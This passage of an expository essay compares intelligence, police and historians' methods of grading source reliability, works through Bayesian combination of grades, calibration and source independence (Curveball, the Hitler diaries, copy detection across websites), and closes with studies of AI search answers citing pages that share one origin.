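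Reports like these are often the ones that matter most. Tucker recalls that in 1973 Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's plan to attack, because analysts relied on what they already believed. He also describes the opposite mistake, in which analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without considering how implausible the story was. Analysts need to know both how well a report fits other information and who confirms it. Under STANAG 2511, however, a well-supported but surprising report and a baseless rumor can both receive a 5.

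### How the British police record what a source knows

British police forces also grade intelligence, and their schemes deal with some of these objections. The older scheme is called 5x5x5 because it has three scales of five grades. It appears in *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, a guidance page from HMRC, the UK tax authority. The current scheme, 3x5x2, appears in the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*, part of the official guidance for police staff.

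| Part of the grade | 5x5x5 | 3x5x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A always reliable; B mostly reliable; C sometimes reliable; D unreliable; E untested | 1 reliable; 2 untested; 3 not reliable |
| Information | 1 known to be true without reservation; 2 known personally to the source but not to the officer; 3 not personally known to the source but corroborated; 4 cannot be judged; 5 suspected to be false or malicious | A known directly to the source; B known indirectly but corroborated; C known indirectly; D not known; E suspected to be false |
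| Handling | Five grades for who may receive the report | P, sharing permitted; C, sharing permitted with conditions |

HMRC gives B35 as a typical 5x5x5 grade for reports that reached it from the National Criminal Intelligence Service. The B meant that the banks, accountants and solicitors behind the reports were mostly reliable. The 3 meant that they had no personal knowledge of what they reported, but other evidence supported it. The final 5 restricted who could see the report.

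Under the old scheme, police already recorded whether a source had personal knowledge, and the new scheme made this the main basis for grading information. It dropped the grade "known to be true without reservation", which was a verdict on the claim and didn't record how anyone knew it. It also added a grade, C, for uncorroborated hearsay, such as something a source had heard from a friend. Officers previously had to grade such information "cannot be judged".

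In the College of Policing's examples, an officer on patrol grades what she sees herself as A, and something a member of the public overheard could be a C. For a B, the supporting intelligence must itself be first-hand, and staff have to make sure it doesn't come from the same original source as the report. The person who receives the information is supposed to ask the source how they know it. That question has a factual answer, which is a big advantage over grading a report "probably true".

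The source scale became cruder, with two grades of reliability instead of the old scheme's four. A source is "reliable" if it is competent and its past information was true, and "not reliable" if it fails either test. New sources and anonymous tips are graded "untested". The police may not have lost much by the change, because people agree so little about what a word like "usually" means.

The new scheme distinguishes between versions of the maternity-ward story that the Admiralty Code treats alike. If the newspaper's reporter attended the board meeting, the story is 1A. If a nurse told him about the meeting, the story is 1C, or 1B once separate first-hand information supports it. A rater can often tell which case applies from the page, because phrases like "our reporter was at the meeting" and "it is understood that" indicate how the writer got the information.

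The scheme still mixes separate questions in one grade, however. An E applies regardless of how the source got the information, so it replaces the grade for how the source knew. If an officer suspects that an eyewitness is lying, the code no longer shows that the person claimed to be an eyewitness. The statistics office's 52 percent becomes 1E, which preserves the contrast in A5, but the scheme has no milder grade for a claim that fits badly without seeming false. C also covers information retold once as well as information retold twenty times.

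The grades are also easy to confuse across schemes, so readers need to know which one produced a grade. The Admiralty Code uses a letter for the source and a number for the information, while 3x5x2 does the reverse. An E source is unreliable in the Admiralty Code but untested in 5x5x5. According to Tucker, French intelligence grades "quality" and "content", which are close to the NATO terms but don't mean quite the same thing.

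Tucker describes a proposal by Tecuci and colleagues (2016) to split the judgment further by dividing a source's believability into competence and credibility. Competence covers whether the source had access to the information and understood it. Credibility covers truthfulness, objectivity and powers of observation. These are very close to the historian's questions about whether an author was able and willing to tell the truth. Tucker objects that a source need not understand a message to deliver it. A mole might give a colleague true secrets to pass to the other side while letting him think they are lies. Tucker is right, but most people who misunderstand what they report will garble it.

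Icard keeps the Admiralty Code's two scales but changes how they combine. In his formal logic, the number sets a starting degree of credibility, and the letter then adjusts it. He chose this order because experiments suggest that officers already give credibility more weight and use reliability only to correct it. This gives a definite procedure for combining the two grades into one, which the code lacks. But the officers' habit isn't necessarily a good rule, and the procedure starts from the same grades, so it can't detect when a grader has given hearsay a 2.

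### The historian and the intelligence officer on the same evidence

The earlier example of the drug company and the pharmacist shows how much the two traditions can differ. A historian prefers the company's report that its drug caused liver damage to the pharmacist's second-hand claim that the drug is harmless.

An officer using the Admiralty Code would probably prefer the pharmacist. Her record is good and her statement fits the other information about the drug, so it is a B2. The company has a history of exaggeration, so it is a D at best, and its report gets a 5 because it contradicts what everyone has said so far. Under 3x5x2, the company's report is 3A and the pharmacist's is 1C. These grades are better because they show that the company had direct knowledge and the pharmacist did not. But neither scheme has a grade for a statement that hurts whoever makes it.

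The historian judges one statement at a time, while the officer's letter grades the source's whole record. The officer's number also grades a single item, but the officer chooses it by comparing the item with other reports, whereas the historian starts with how the statement came about. The methods differ partly because an agency may use the same source for years and learn how its reports turned out, while a historian with one charter from an unknown clerk has no record to consult.

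The officer pays much less attention to authenticity. An officer grading the Donation of Constantine in 1430, ten years before Valla attacked it, might well have given it a B2, because popes cited it and almost everyone accepted it. The table lists authenticity as one of several grounds for the letter, but doesn't explain how to test it. In STANAG 2511 the letter depends only on past use of the source. Such a scale works particularly badly for a forged document, because the record belongs to the supposed author, who didn't write it.

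The police take provenance more seriously than NATO does. The Association of Chief Police Officers' *Guidance on the Management of Police Information* (2010) includes establishing provenance in the purpose of 5x5x5, and recommends that one person record the information and another evaluate it. The College of Policing's *Intelligence report*, an earlier version of the 3x5x2 guidance, requires staff to establish provenance where possible and to list the databases they searched. But the grade can record only one step of the information's path, either from the event to the source or from somebody else to the source. A historian tries to follow every step and treats a gap in the path as a finding.

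The historian produces an argument, which readers can check part by part. Valla's readers could look up "satraps", and they could reject the joke about the Roman church while accepting the point about Constantinople. Readers can't examine a B2 this way because it doesn't include the reasons for the grade. The police do write down reasons for the grades "not reliable" and "suspected to be false", but in a risk assessment that stays inside the intelligence unit. A code is quick to write and read, however. An analyst can sort a thousand graded reports in a morning and see at once that two graders disagree, which is much harder to establish from two essays.

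Many of these differences come from secrecy. Historians name their sources so that other scholars can test them. HMRC says the police model lets people evaluate intelligence correctly when they don't know the original source. The text of a police report must not reveal whether the source is a person or a device, or how close it was to the events, so the grade has to provide information that the text can't include.

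Raters of web answers can open the page and examine it as a historian would, with no informant to protect. Like an intelligence officer, they have to give a number, but they can record their reasons with it.

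## Turning two grades into one probability

Suppose an officer knows that the enemy will attack one of two camps tomorrow. A B3 report names camp X and a C2 report names camp Y. The Admiralty Code has no rule for ranking the two, so the officer can't tell from the grades alone which camp needs reinforcements. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked US Army officers to make choices of this kind. On average, they judged a C2 report 74 percent likely to be true and a B3 report 67 percent likely, but these figures only show how the officers interpreted the grades.

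A training reward raises the same difficulty because it has to be one number. In *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker argues that probability theory already provides the missing rule for combining the code's two grades, and that the grades are inputs to a calculation nobody has carried out.

### Bayes' rule

Tucker reads the number grade as a prior probability, or how likely the claim was given everything the analyst knew before the report came in. He reads the letter grade as a likelihood, or the probability that the source would make this report if the claim is true. The reader wants the posterior probability, which is how likely the claim is given the report as well.

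Bayes' rule connects the three. Multiply the prior by the likelihood, then divide by the overall probability of getting the report, whether the claim is true or false. Tucker calls this last quantity the expectedness of the report. If H means that the claim is true and R means that the source reports it, then

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / P(R)

where P(R | H) is the probability of R given H. The source might report a true claim or a false one, so the expectedness has two parts:

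P(R) = P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | not H) × P(not H)

Suppose a business website reports on takeovers. When a company is in takeover talks, the site reports them with probability 0.8. When there are no talks, it reports them anyway with probability 0.1. The site now reports that a certain company is in talks. The company has been short of money, and a well-informed reader would have put the chance of talks at 0.2 before seeing the report.

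Imagine 1,000 companies in that position. About 200 are in talks, and the site reports 160 of them. The other 800 are not, but the site mistakenly reports 80 of them. Of the 240 reports, 160 are right, so the posterior is 160/240, or 0.67.

If the company's founder has always refused to sell, the prior might be only 0.02. Of 1,000 such companies, 20 are in talks, and the site reports 16 of them. It also wrongly reports talks at 98 of the other 980. That makes 16 of the 114 reports right, so the posterior is 0.14. A reader who trusted both reports equally because the site's record is the same would badly overrate the second.

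### Why one letter is not enough

The calculation needed three numbers, but the code has grades for only two of them. It has no grade for the 0.1 rate at which the source reports things that haven't happened.

How often a site reports nonexistent talks matters a great deal. Suppose the prior is still 0.2 and a site reports 80 percent of real talks but also 40 percent of nonexistent ones. Its report raises the probability that a talk is real only to 0.33. A report from a cautious site, which reports only 30 percent of real talks but just 1 percent of nonexistent ones, raises it to 0.88. If the letter stood for the likelihood alone, the cautious site would get the worst grade of the three, although its reports are the most believable.

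One letter might stand for both rates if it graded their ratio. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is 8 for the original site, 2 for the careless one and 30 for the cautious one. A reader needs only this ratio to weigh a report, because it multiplies the odds on the claim. A prior of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is the same 0.67 probability as before.

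But the ratio alone isn't enough to interpret a site's silence. A site that reports 8 percent of real talks and 1 percent of nonexistent ones also has a ratio of 8. If the original site reports nothing, the probability of talks falls from a prior of 0.2 to 0.05, because that site would probably have reported real talks. If the other site reports nothing, the probability falls only to 0.19.

A reader who has only one figure for a source has to guess the other. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, did this by assuming that an informant is equally likely to be right whichever answer is true. Their 227 participants, all Canadian graduates, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using a background check and two informants with Admiralty grades. In the paper's worked example, the background check gives a 0.75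 probability that the suspect is a street artist. An F3 informant agrees, and because the participant expects this informant to be right with probability 0.55, the figure rises to 0.79. Then an A1 informant, expected to be right with probability 0.95, says the suspect is a gang member. Under the assumption, this informant would say the same of a street artist with probability 0.05, so the probability that the suspect is a street artist falls to 0.16.

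The assumption is natural when an informant picks one of two labels, but it works less well for a website that chooses what to write about. Applying it to the takeover site would change the 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the posterior from 0.67 to 0.50.

The missing rate can also change which camp the officer should reinforce. Suppose the officer's prior is 0.4 for camp X and 0.6 for camp Y. The C source names Y with probability 0.6 if Y is the target and 0.2 if it isn't. The B source names X with probability 0.8 if X is the target and 0.1 if it isn't. If neither source influenced the other, camp X is the more likely target, at 64 percent. If the B source's probability of wrongly naming X is 0.2 instead, the probability for camp X falls to 47 percent and the officer should reinforce camp Y. The grades are B3 and C2 in both cases, so no fixed ranking of the two grades could be right in both.

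### Counting the same trust twice

Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the prior leaves out the report and any trust in its source. Suppose a grader sees the takeover story, trusts the site, and so records the claim's credibility as 0.67. A reader who uses that figure as the prior multiplies odds of 2 to 1 by 8 for the site's reliability and gets 16 to 1, or 0.94. This counts the site's reliability twice, as if there had been two independent reports.

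This mistake is hard to avoid. Samet points out that when a grader knows only who made a claim, the source's reliability is the best available estimate of the report's accuracy. A grader who must choose a number will therefore tend to base it on the letter. The code allows a 6 in such cases, but a 6 doesn't give the reader a prior.

A grade of 1 can also lead to double counting, because it means an independent source has already confirmed the claim. If the analyst also receives the confirming report separately, she may count it twice, once as part of the grade and once on its own. Tucker objects to putting confirmation in the prior at all. Agreement between independent sources is evidence for the claim, so in his scheme it belongs with the reports.

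Karvetski and Mandel instead used an informant's whole grade, such as A1, to measure how far to trust the informant's claim, and took the prior from the background check. They also told participants that the informants had not seen the check or talked to each other. This prevents double counting in an experiment, but in an agency, the officer who gave the claim a "1" may well have read the background check first.

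### Whether a report can be more certain than its source

Tucker argues that when a single source supports a claim, the posterior can't be higher than the source's reliability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the reliability multiplied by the prior and divided by the expectedness. The prior is never more than 1, and he adds that the expectedness is never lower than the reliability, so the prior divided by the expectedness can't raise the result above the reliability.

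The takeover site is a counterexample if reliability means the 0.8 chance that it reports talks when they are real. Suppose other evidence has already made the talks 90 percent probable. The chance that the talks are real and the site reports them is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chance that they aren't real and the site reports them anyway is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The expectedness of the report is the sum, 0.73, which is lower than 0.8. The posterior probability that the talks are real is 0.72/0.73, or about 0.99.

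The problem is the premise about expectedness. Expectedness is a weighted average of the source's two rates, here 0.8 and 0.1, so it lies between them. For any source that reports true claims more often than false ones, expectedness can't be higher than the reliability, which is nearly the reverse of what Tucker says. With this site, every prior above one-third produces a posterior above 0.8. This is right, because a reader who was already 90 percent sure has no reason to become less sure when a fairly good source agrees.

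Tucker's limit does hold in one important case. Suppose a source reports a seven-digit code correctly with probability 0.8, and otherwise gives one of the 9,999,999 wrong codes at random. If the reader starts with no idea what the code is, each code has a prior of one in ten million, and Bayes' rule makes the reported code exactly 0.8 probable. The prior is tiny, but so is the chance that a mistake would produce that particular code. The reader knows about the code only through the source, so the reader's confidence in it can't exceed the source's accuracy.

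This example also complicates Tucker's warning about detail. He argues that extra detail should make an uncorroborated report harder to believe, because a detailed claim has a lower prior. His example is "Curveball", an Iraqi defector who gave German intelligence a detailed account of mobile weapons laboratories. Before he spoke, Iraq was much less likely to have those laboratories than to have banned weapons of some kind. Tucker says the American and German services believed him partly because his story was so detailed.

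A seven-digit code also has a very low prior, yet one source can make it 80 percent probable, because someone who misremembers a code is unlikely to arrive at any particular wrong one. A liar, however, can choose a story that listeners are ready to believe and add as many details as he likes. Detail should therefore reassure a reader worried about slips of memory, but not one worried about lies.

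### What survives a chain of retellings

Tucker's other measure of reliability is the share of information that survives being passed on, which information theorists call "fidelity". For a chain of two people, it gave 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Multiplying is a sensible way to measure the loss, but 0.45 isn't the probability that the claim is true.

Suppose the message is a yes or no about whether a hospital ward will close. It gets through both people intact with probability 0.45. Otherwise it is lost and the reader hears a random yes or no, which is right half the time. The reader therefore hears the correct answer with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725. If the reader hears "yes", the probability that the ward will close is 0.725 with a prior of 0.5, 0.05 with a prior of 0.02, and 0.96 with a prior of 0.9, although the message is equally likely to get through intact in each case. If the message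 were a seven-digit code, a random guess would almost never be right, so the reader would hear the correct code with probability about 0.45.

*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) found a related mistake. Soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters imagined two urns, one with, say, 95 red balls and 5 blue, and the other with the colors reversed. A coin toss picked the urn, somebody drew a ball, and an agent who might tell the truth only 60 percent of the time reported its color. The soldiers then gave odds on which urn the ball came from.

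Suppose the agent reports red. If the ball came from the mostly red urn, the probability of that report is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, because he could have drawn red and told the truth or drawn blue and lied. If the ball came from the other urn, the probability is 0.41. The urns were equally likely to begin with, so there is a 59 percent chance that the ball came from the mostly red one.

Most of the soldiers simply worked out the odds as if the report were true, then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. In this problem, a soldier who started from the correct 19 to 1 would get 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 to 1, or 92 percent. The shortcut ignores the possibility that the agent drew a blue ball and lied. It would give odds of 9.5 to 1 even for an agent who told the truth half the time, whose reports would be worthless. Johnson found that the soldiers were usually too cautious about strong evidence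 from reliable agents, which offset part of the error. A developer who multiplied a page's trust score by a plausibility score would be using a similar shortcut, without the caution that partly offset the soldiers' error.

### Samet's single probability

Samet proposed replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. The officer would estimate it from everything available, including the source's reliability, reports that agree or disagree, and the time and place. The agency would still keep a record of each source's reliability and revise it as results came in, perhaps with separate figures for different kinds of information. That record would help the agency decide which sources to use and give officers a default probability when they knew nothing else about a report.

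His main reason was clarity, since "The probability that camp X will be attacked tomorrow is .70" leaves much less room for interpretation than "probably true". NATO analysts had made a similar case in 1970, adding that numbers need no translation and that computers can process them. Of Samet's 37 officers, 21 favored a single scale. When asked about its format, 18 of the 37 wanted words and numbers together, 11 wanted numbers alone and 8 wanted words alone.

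The greatest advantage of a probability is that somebody can check it. By Samet's test, 70 percent of the reports an officer rates at 70 percent should turn out to be true, a property called calibration. He expected "formidable problems" in getting officers calibrated and suggested training them with feedback on their results.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If 70 percent of all reports are true, an officer who rates every one at 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished good reports from bad ones. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true report counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better.

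Take ten reports, seven of them true. The table gives the scores of four imaginary officers.

| Probabilities stated | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every report | (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for every report | (10 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 for every report | (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 for the true reports, 0.2 for the false | (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04) / 10 | 0.02 |

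The overconfident officer scores worse than the one who never commits either way, and the officer who can tell the reports apart scores best by far. Officers also get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, so one who thinks a report is 70 percent likely to be true does best by writing 0.7. To score a B2 this way, someone must first decide what probability it stands for.

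Scoring requires somebody to find out what happened. The outcome of a takeover rumor is usually known within a year, but many claims on the web never get a clear answer. The claims that do may be easier to judge, so an officer's score on them may overstate how well he judges the rest.

A single probability also omits the reasons behind it, which matter when the evidence changes. Suppose two takeover reports are each given a probability of 0.67. The first claim had a prior of 0.2, and a good site raised it. The second was already at 0.67, and its site added nothing. If both sites turn out to have invented their stories, the first claim should drop back to about 0.2 and the second should stay at 0.67, but a reader who has only the final number can't know this. She also can't safely combine the number with her own evidence, because the officer may already have counted it.

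Samet's separate record of sources would recover some of this information, but not the prior. The officer could write the prior and the source's two rates beside the result. This takes longer than writing "B2", but the reader can then see where the 0.67 came from and which part of it to dispute.

### The charge of false precision

A figure like 0.1 is hard to base on data, because few people have counted how often a website reports takeover talks that never took place. Tucker cites a standard objection to using Bayes' rule on such evidence, that the numbers are imprecise at best and arbitrary at worst. The Central Intelligence Agency's 1975 handbook on Bayesian analysis discussed this objection.

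The takeover example supports the objection. A reasonable person might put the prior between 0.1 and 0.3 and the false-report rate between 0.05 and 0.2. Even if everyone accepts the 0.8, the posterior ranges from 0.31 to 0.87. Printing "0.67" without that range would suggest more precision than the inputs support.

Tucker answers that choosing between hypotheses often doesn't require precise numbers. An analyst can give each uncertain figure a range of values, and if the results for the competing hypotheses are far enough apart, the choice is the same whichever values in the range are correct. He also regards the probabilities as personal judgments, like the betting odds someone would consider fair, but says they aren't arbitrary, because people can give reasons for them.

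His reply is strongest in the case he designed it for, where several independent sources agree on something detailed. It helps less with a single report. The range from 0.31 to 0.87 runs from "probably false" to "probably true", so the analyst can't choose between them without better figures. When the prior is more extreme, rough numbers are good enough. With the same doubt about the false-report rate, a prior between 0.85 and 0.95 gives a posterior between 0.96 and nearly 1, and a prior between 0.01 and 0.04 gives a posterior no higher than 0.4.

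Going back to letters wouldn't remove the uncertainty. An officer who writes "usually reliable" is just as unsure of the false-report rate as one who writes 0.1, but the uncertainty is harder to notice in words. Writing "0.67, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9" lets the reader see the uncertainty and recognize that a better estimate of the site's false-report rate would be worth having.

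## Deciding whether sources are independent

In the takeover example, one site's report raised the probability of talks from 0.2 to 0.67. If a second, equally good site reports the talks after making its own inquiries, the odds are multiplied by 8 again and the probability rises to 0.94. If the second site copied the first, the probability stays at 0.67.

Readers often can't tell which happened. Suppose the second site has a 50 percent chance of repeating whatever the first one publishes. Once the first site has run the story, the second will run it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the talks are real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if they aren't. Its report then multiplies the odds that the talks are real by only 1.6, which brings the probability to 0.77. Even a 10 percent chance of copying reduces the multiplier from 8 to 4.3.

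This is why historians and intelligence agencies both give so much weight to agreement between independent sources.

### Why agreement is evidence

In *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker imagines an analyst who wants to know a seven-digit phone number. The first person she asks can't remember it, so she tells him to blurt out any seven digits. His answer is worthless by itself. Then a second person, who has had no contact with the first, guesses the same number. A random guess would have only one chance in ten million of matching the first answer, so the two people almost certainly got the number from somewhere, though neither trusted his own answer.

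Suppose the analyst had thought there was a one in a thousand chance that both guesses would come from a shared source, such as a half-forgotten glimpse of the number. A shared source would make a match nearly certain, so the match changes the odds from about 1,000 to 1 against a shared source to about 10,000 to 1 in favor.

The shared source may still be the wrong one. Tucker mentions that both people might be repeating a familiar number, such as a taxi company's. People also guess some numbers more often than others. If one person in a hundred guesses 1234567, two people will both guess it once in ten thousand tries, a thousand times the calculated rate.

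Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence. If each guess matches the first with probability p, then n guesses all agree with probability p^(n−1). For coin tosses, p is 0.5, so seven guesses all agree 1.6 percent of the time and eight all agree 0.8 percent. Tucker says it takes seven guesses, rather than eight, to get below 1 percent because he includes a factor for the first guess, which he leaves out in the phone example.

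Real sources may also have a reason to prefer one answer. Tucker recalls that before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, Maronite Christian sources assured Israeli intelligence that the invaders would be welcome. The losing side in a civil war wants foreign help and is likely to give such assurances whether or not they are true. If eight people would each say "yes" with probability 0.9 regardless of the facts, there is a 43 percent chance that all eight will say it. That chance doesn't fall below 1 percent until there are 44 people. Agreement is more convincing when the claim goes against the interests of everyone who makes it.

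### Tucker's three stages

Tucker divides the analyst's work into three stages. In the first, the coincidence calculation, the analyst asks whether the matching reports have a common origin or arose separately. A common origin doesn't make a claim true, because copies of a false story also have one.

The analyst next works out how the information traveled from its origin to each source. Two people count as two witnesses if the information reached them separately, but as one if one told the other or both heard it from the same go-between. The analyst also has to rule out a conspiracy. When a source claims to speak for a network of informants, the analyst has to check that the network exists, because it may be invented, as it is in Graham Greene's novel *Our Man in Havana*.

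Finally, the analyst asks what the origin was. Suppose two agents who don't know of each other report that a country has bought aluminum tubes. The purchase is then close to certain, but the tubes could be for rockets or for nuclear centrifuges. More reports of the purchase would not show which, so the analyst needs technical knowledge and other evidence.

Historians carry out the second stage for manuscripts by drawing up a family tree of copies. A hundred manuscripts of one chronicle may help an editor establish what the chronicler wrote, but they are only one source for the battle he described. Tucker applies the idea to witnesses, whose phone records or movements may show that they had a chance to compare stories.

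He calls sources independent when no information has passed between them, even if one influenced another. Suppose several witnesses have sworn each other to secrecy. An investigator gets one to talk, then tells the others that this witness has talked but not what he said. They talk because he did, but their accounts are still independent. Likewise, the broadcaster in the maternity-ward example could have confirmed the newspaper's story even if it had started its inquiries because of that story. Two newspapers that rewrite the same press release can't confirm each other, even if neither has seen the other's article.

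### Curveball

The defector known as Curveball was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, a chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of what he had told German intelligence about Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants (Tucker mistakenly calls the weapons chemical). In October 2002, US agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2007), Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on Curveball as his main source on these weapons when he addressed the United Nations Security Council in February 2003.

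The estimate attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. There were four, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. One of the others, a second asylum seeker, took back his story in October 2003. Another had links to an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again within months.

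Several allied intelligence services had also judged Curveball's core account reliable, but they were all assessing the same man's story. The Defense Intelligence Agency considered itself a "conduit" and made no attempt to check his honesty. CIA analysts, who had no direct access to him, judged his story by its technical detail and how well it fitted what they already believed. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the German officer who supervised the case as saying, "We had always told them it was not proven".

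Much of the supporting evidence confirmed details other than the claim itself. Buildings he had described did exist, and American contractors found that a plant of his design would work. At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer objected that such evidence showed only that the source had been to the place, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public information. One satellite image bore directly on his story, showing a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts set it aside, speculating that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

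The CIA did not question Curveball directly until March 2004, a year after the invasion. By then investigators knew that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program had begun there. He had also been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed twelve people. The CIA concluded that he had made up his story.

Tucker thinks that if the agencies had investigated where the testimony about Iraq's weapons came from, they would probably have traced it back to political organizations in the West. This doesn't seem to be true of Curveball's testimony. The CIA found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed him, and suspected that he had lied to get asylum. People who have never met can have similar motives for telling similar lies, so checking whether sources have communicated isn't enough to show that they're independent.

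### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983, the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had acquired about sixty volumes of Hitler's diaries. One of its reporters, Gerd Heidemann, had bought them for millions of marks from Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia who had forged them. The story of how they had survived began with a real event, the crash of a plane carrying some of Hitler's papers in April 1945. The crash made it possible that lost papers existed, but it wasn't evidence that the diaries were among them.

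*Stern* had asked handwriting experts to compare sample pages with other documents thought to be in Hitler's hand, and they had concluded that the same person wrote both. But Kujau had reportedly forged some of the comparison documents too. In those cases, the experts correctly matched the handwriting but attributed it to the wrong person. Asking more experts wouldn't have helped if they had all received the same samples.

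West Germany's Federal Archives exposed the forgery about two weeks after the announcement. Its tests found materials that manufacturers began using only after the war. Kujau had also copied from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, including its mistakes, so anyone who checked the diaries against the published record would have found them consistent with it. An intelligence officer who graded the contents by their fit with other information could have given them a 2.

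### Estimating copying from shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can also help a program find websites that copy from each other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, describe a method they first published in 2009 for sites that list the same kind of fact. In their example, five sites list the employers of five computer scientists. Site 1 is right about everyone. Sites 4 and 5 copied from Site 3, and Site 5 added a mistake of its own.

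| Researcher | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

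A majority vote is wrong about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy, because Site 3 in effect votes three times.

The method relies on there usually being one right answer and many wrong ones. Let A₁ and A₂ be the shares of questions that two sites get right, and suppose each question has n equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, they give the same wrong answer with probability

(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

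If the second site copies a share c of its entries from the first, the probability is

c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

Suppose both sites are right 80 percent of the time, there are ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its entries. The first formula gives 0.004 and the second 0.161, so each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, because accurate sites agree anyway. A disagreement divides them by 5. Ten shared right answers raise the odds about sixfold, much less than a single shared mistake does.

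To tell which of two sites copied the other, the program can compare a site's accuracy on the entries they share with its accuracy on the rest of its entries. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a large difference suggests that the site copied the shared entries.

The program needs information about which answers are wrong, but that is what its user is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues handle this by repeating the calculation. The program starts by treating all sites as equally accurate and estimates which sites copy. It uses this estimate to choose the most likely answers, recalculates each site's accuracy from them, and repeats these steps until the accuracies stabilize. It has to allow for copying from the start, because otherwise a heavily copied site's mistakes can win the first vote and then look like right answers that it shares with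 its copiers.

Copiers keep part of their vote, because they may have found some entries themselves. If the program treats Sites 3, 4 and 5 as certainly linked by copying, and again uses a copying rate of 80 percent, Site 3 keeps its full vote, Site 4 gets 0.2 of a vote and Site 5 gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For Dewitt's employer, Wisconsin then has 1.24 votes and Microsoft Research has about 2. The same correction also produces the right employer for Halevy. For Carey, BEA still leads UCI by 1.24 to 1, and UCI, the right answer, wins only when the program also gives Site 1 more weight for its accuracy.

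Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed who wrote computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote was right for 71 of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also allowing for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89. A vote among just the ten stores that others copied most was right 58 percent of the time, so a site that others repeat isn't necessarily reliable.

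The assumption that wrong answers are equally likely is doubtful, because some mistakes are common. If everyone who gets a question wrong makes the same mistake, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 40. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method also fails when sites copy from a good source, since they then share few mistakes. The survey adds that the basic method considers only direct copying between two sites, though several sites may copy one source or copy each other's copies. Later methods model more general correlations between sources. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. The bookstores alone made about 385,000 pairs, and *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) deals with larger collections.

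Two web pages that answer the same medical question may share only a handful of claims, too few for this kind of statistical analysis. Programs that look for copied articles usually compare wording instead.

### Copies in the news and in AI answers

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. Their program split the start of each article into overlapping five-word strings and looked for articles from different outlets that shared most of them. It found a near-copy for 18.9 percent of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28 percent of the full collection and left out the near-copies of many articles.

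They classified 150 of the matching pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news agency story. In another 40, the outlets had the same owner, and in 22, one had licensed the material. In eight pairs, the outlets had reproduced a press release, and in one pair, one outlet had republished the other's article. The remaining 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices.

AI answers often cite several pages that share one origin. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed an automatic correctness check, but 85 of them (33 percent) cited several pages for the main claim that all traced back to one origin. Another 27 had no valid citation or only one supporting source.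 Excluding those 27, the share of answers whose cited pages had a single origin is 37 percent.

These figures describe one service, and other assistants may do better or worse. The number of citations doesn't show whether the sources are independent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer and Gemini 7.3, but fourteen pages can have a single origin. Counting different websites doesn't solve the problem either, because nearly every answer passed when Zhao and colleagues defined independence that way.

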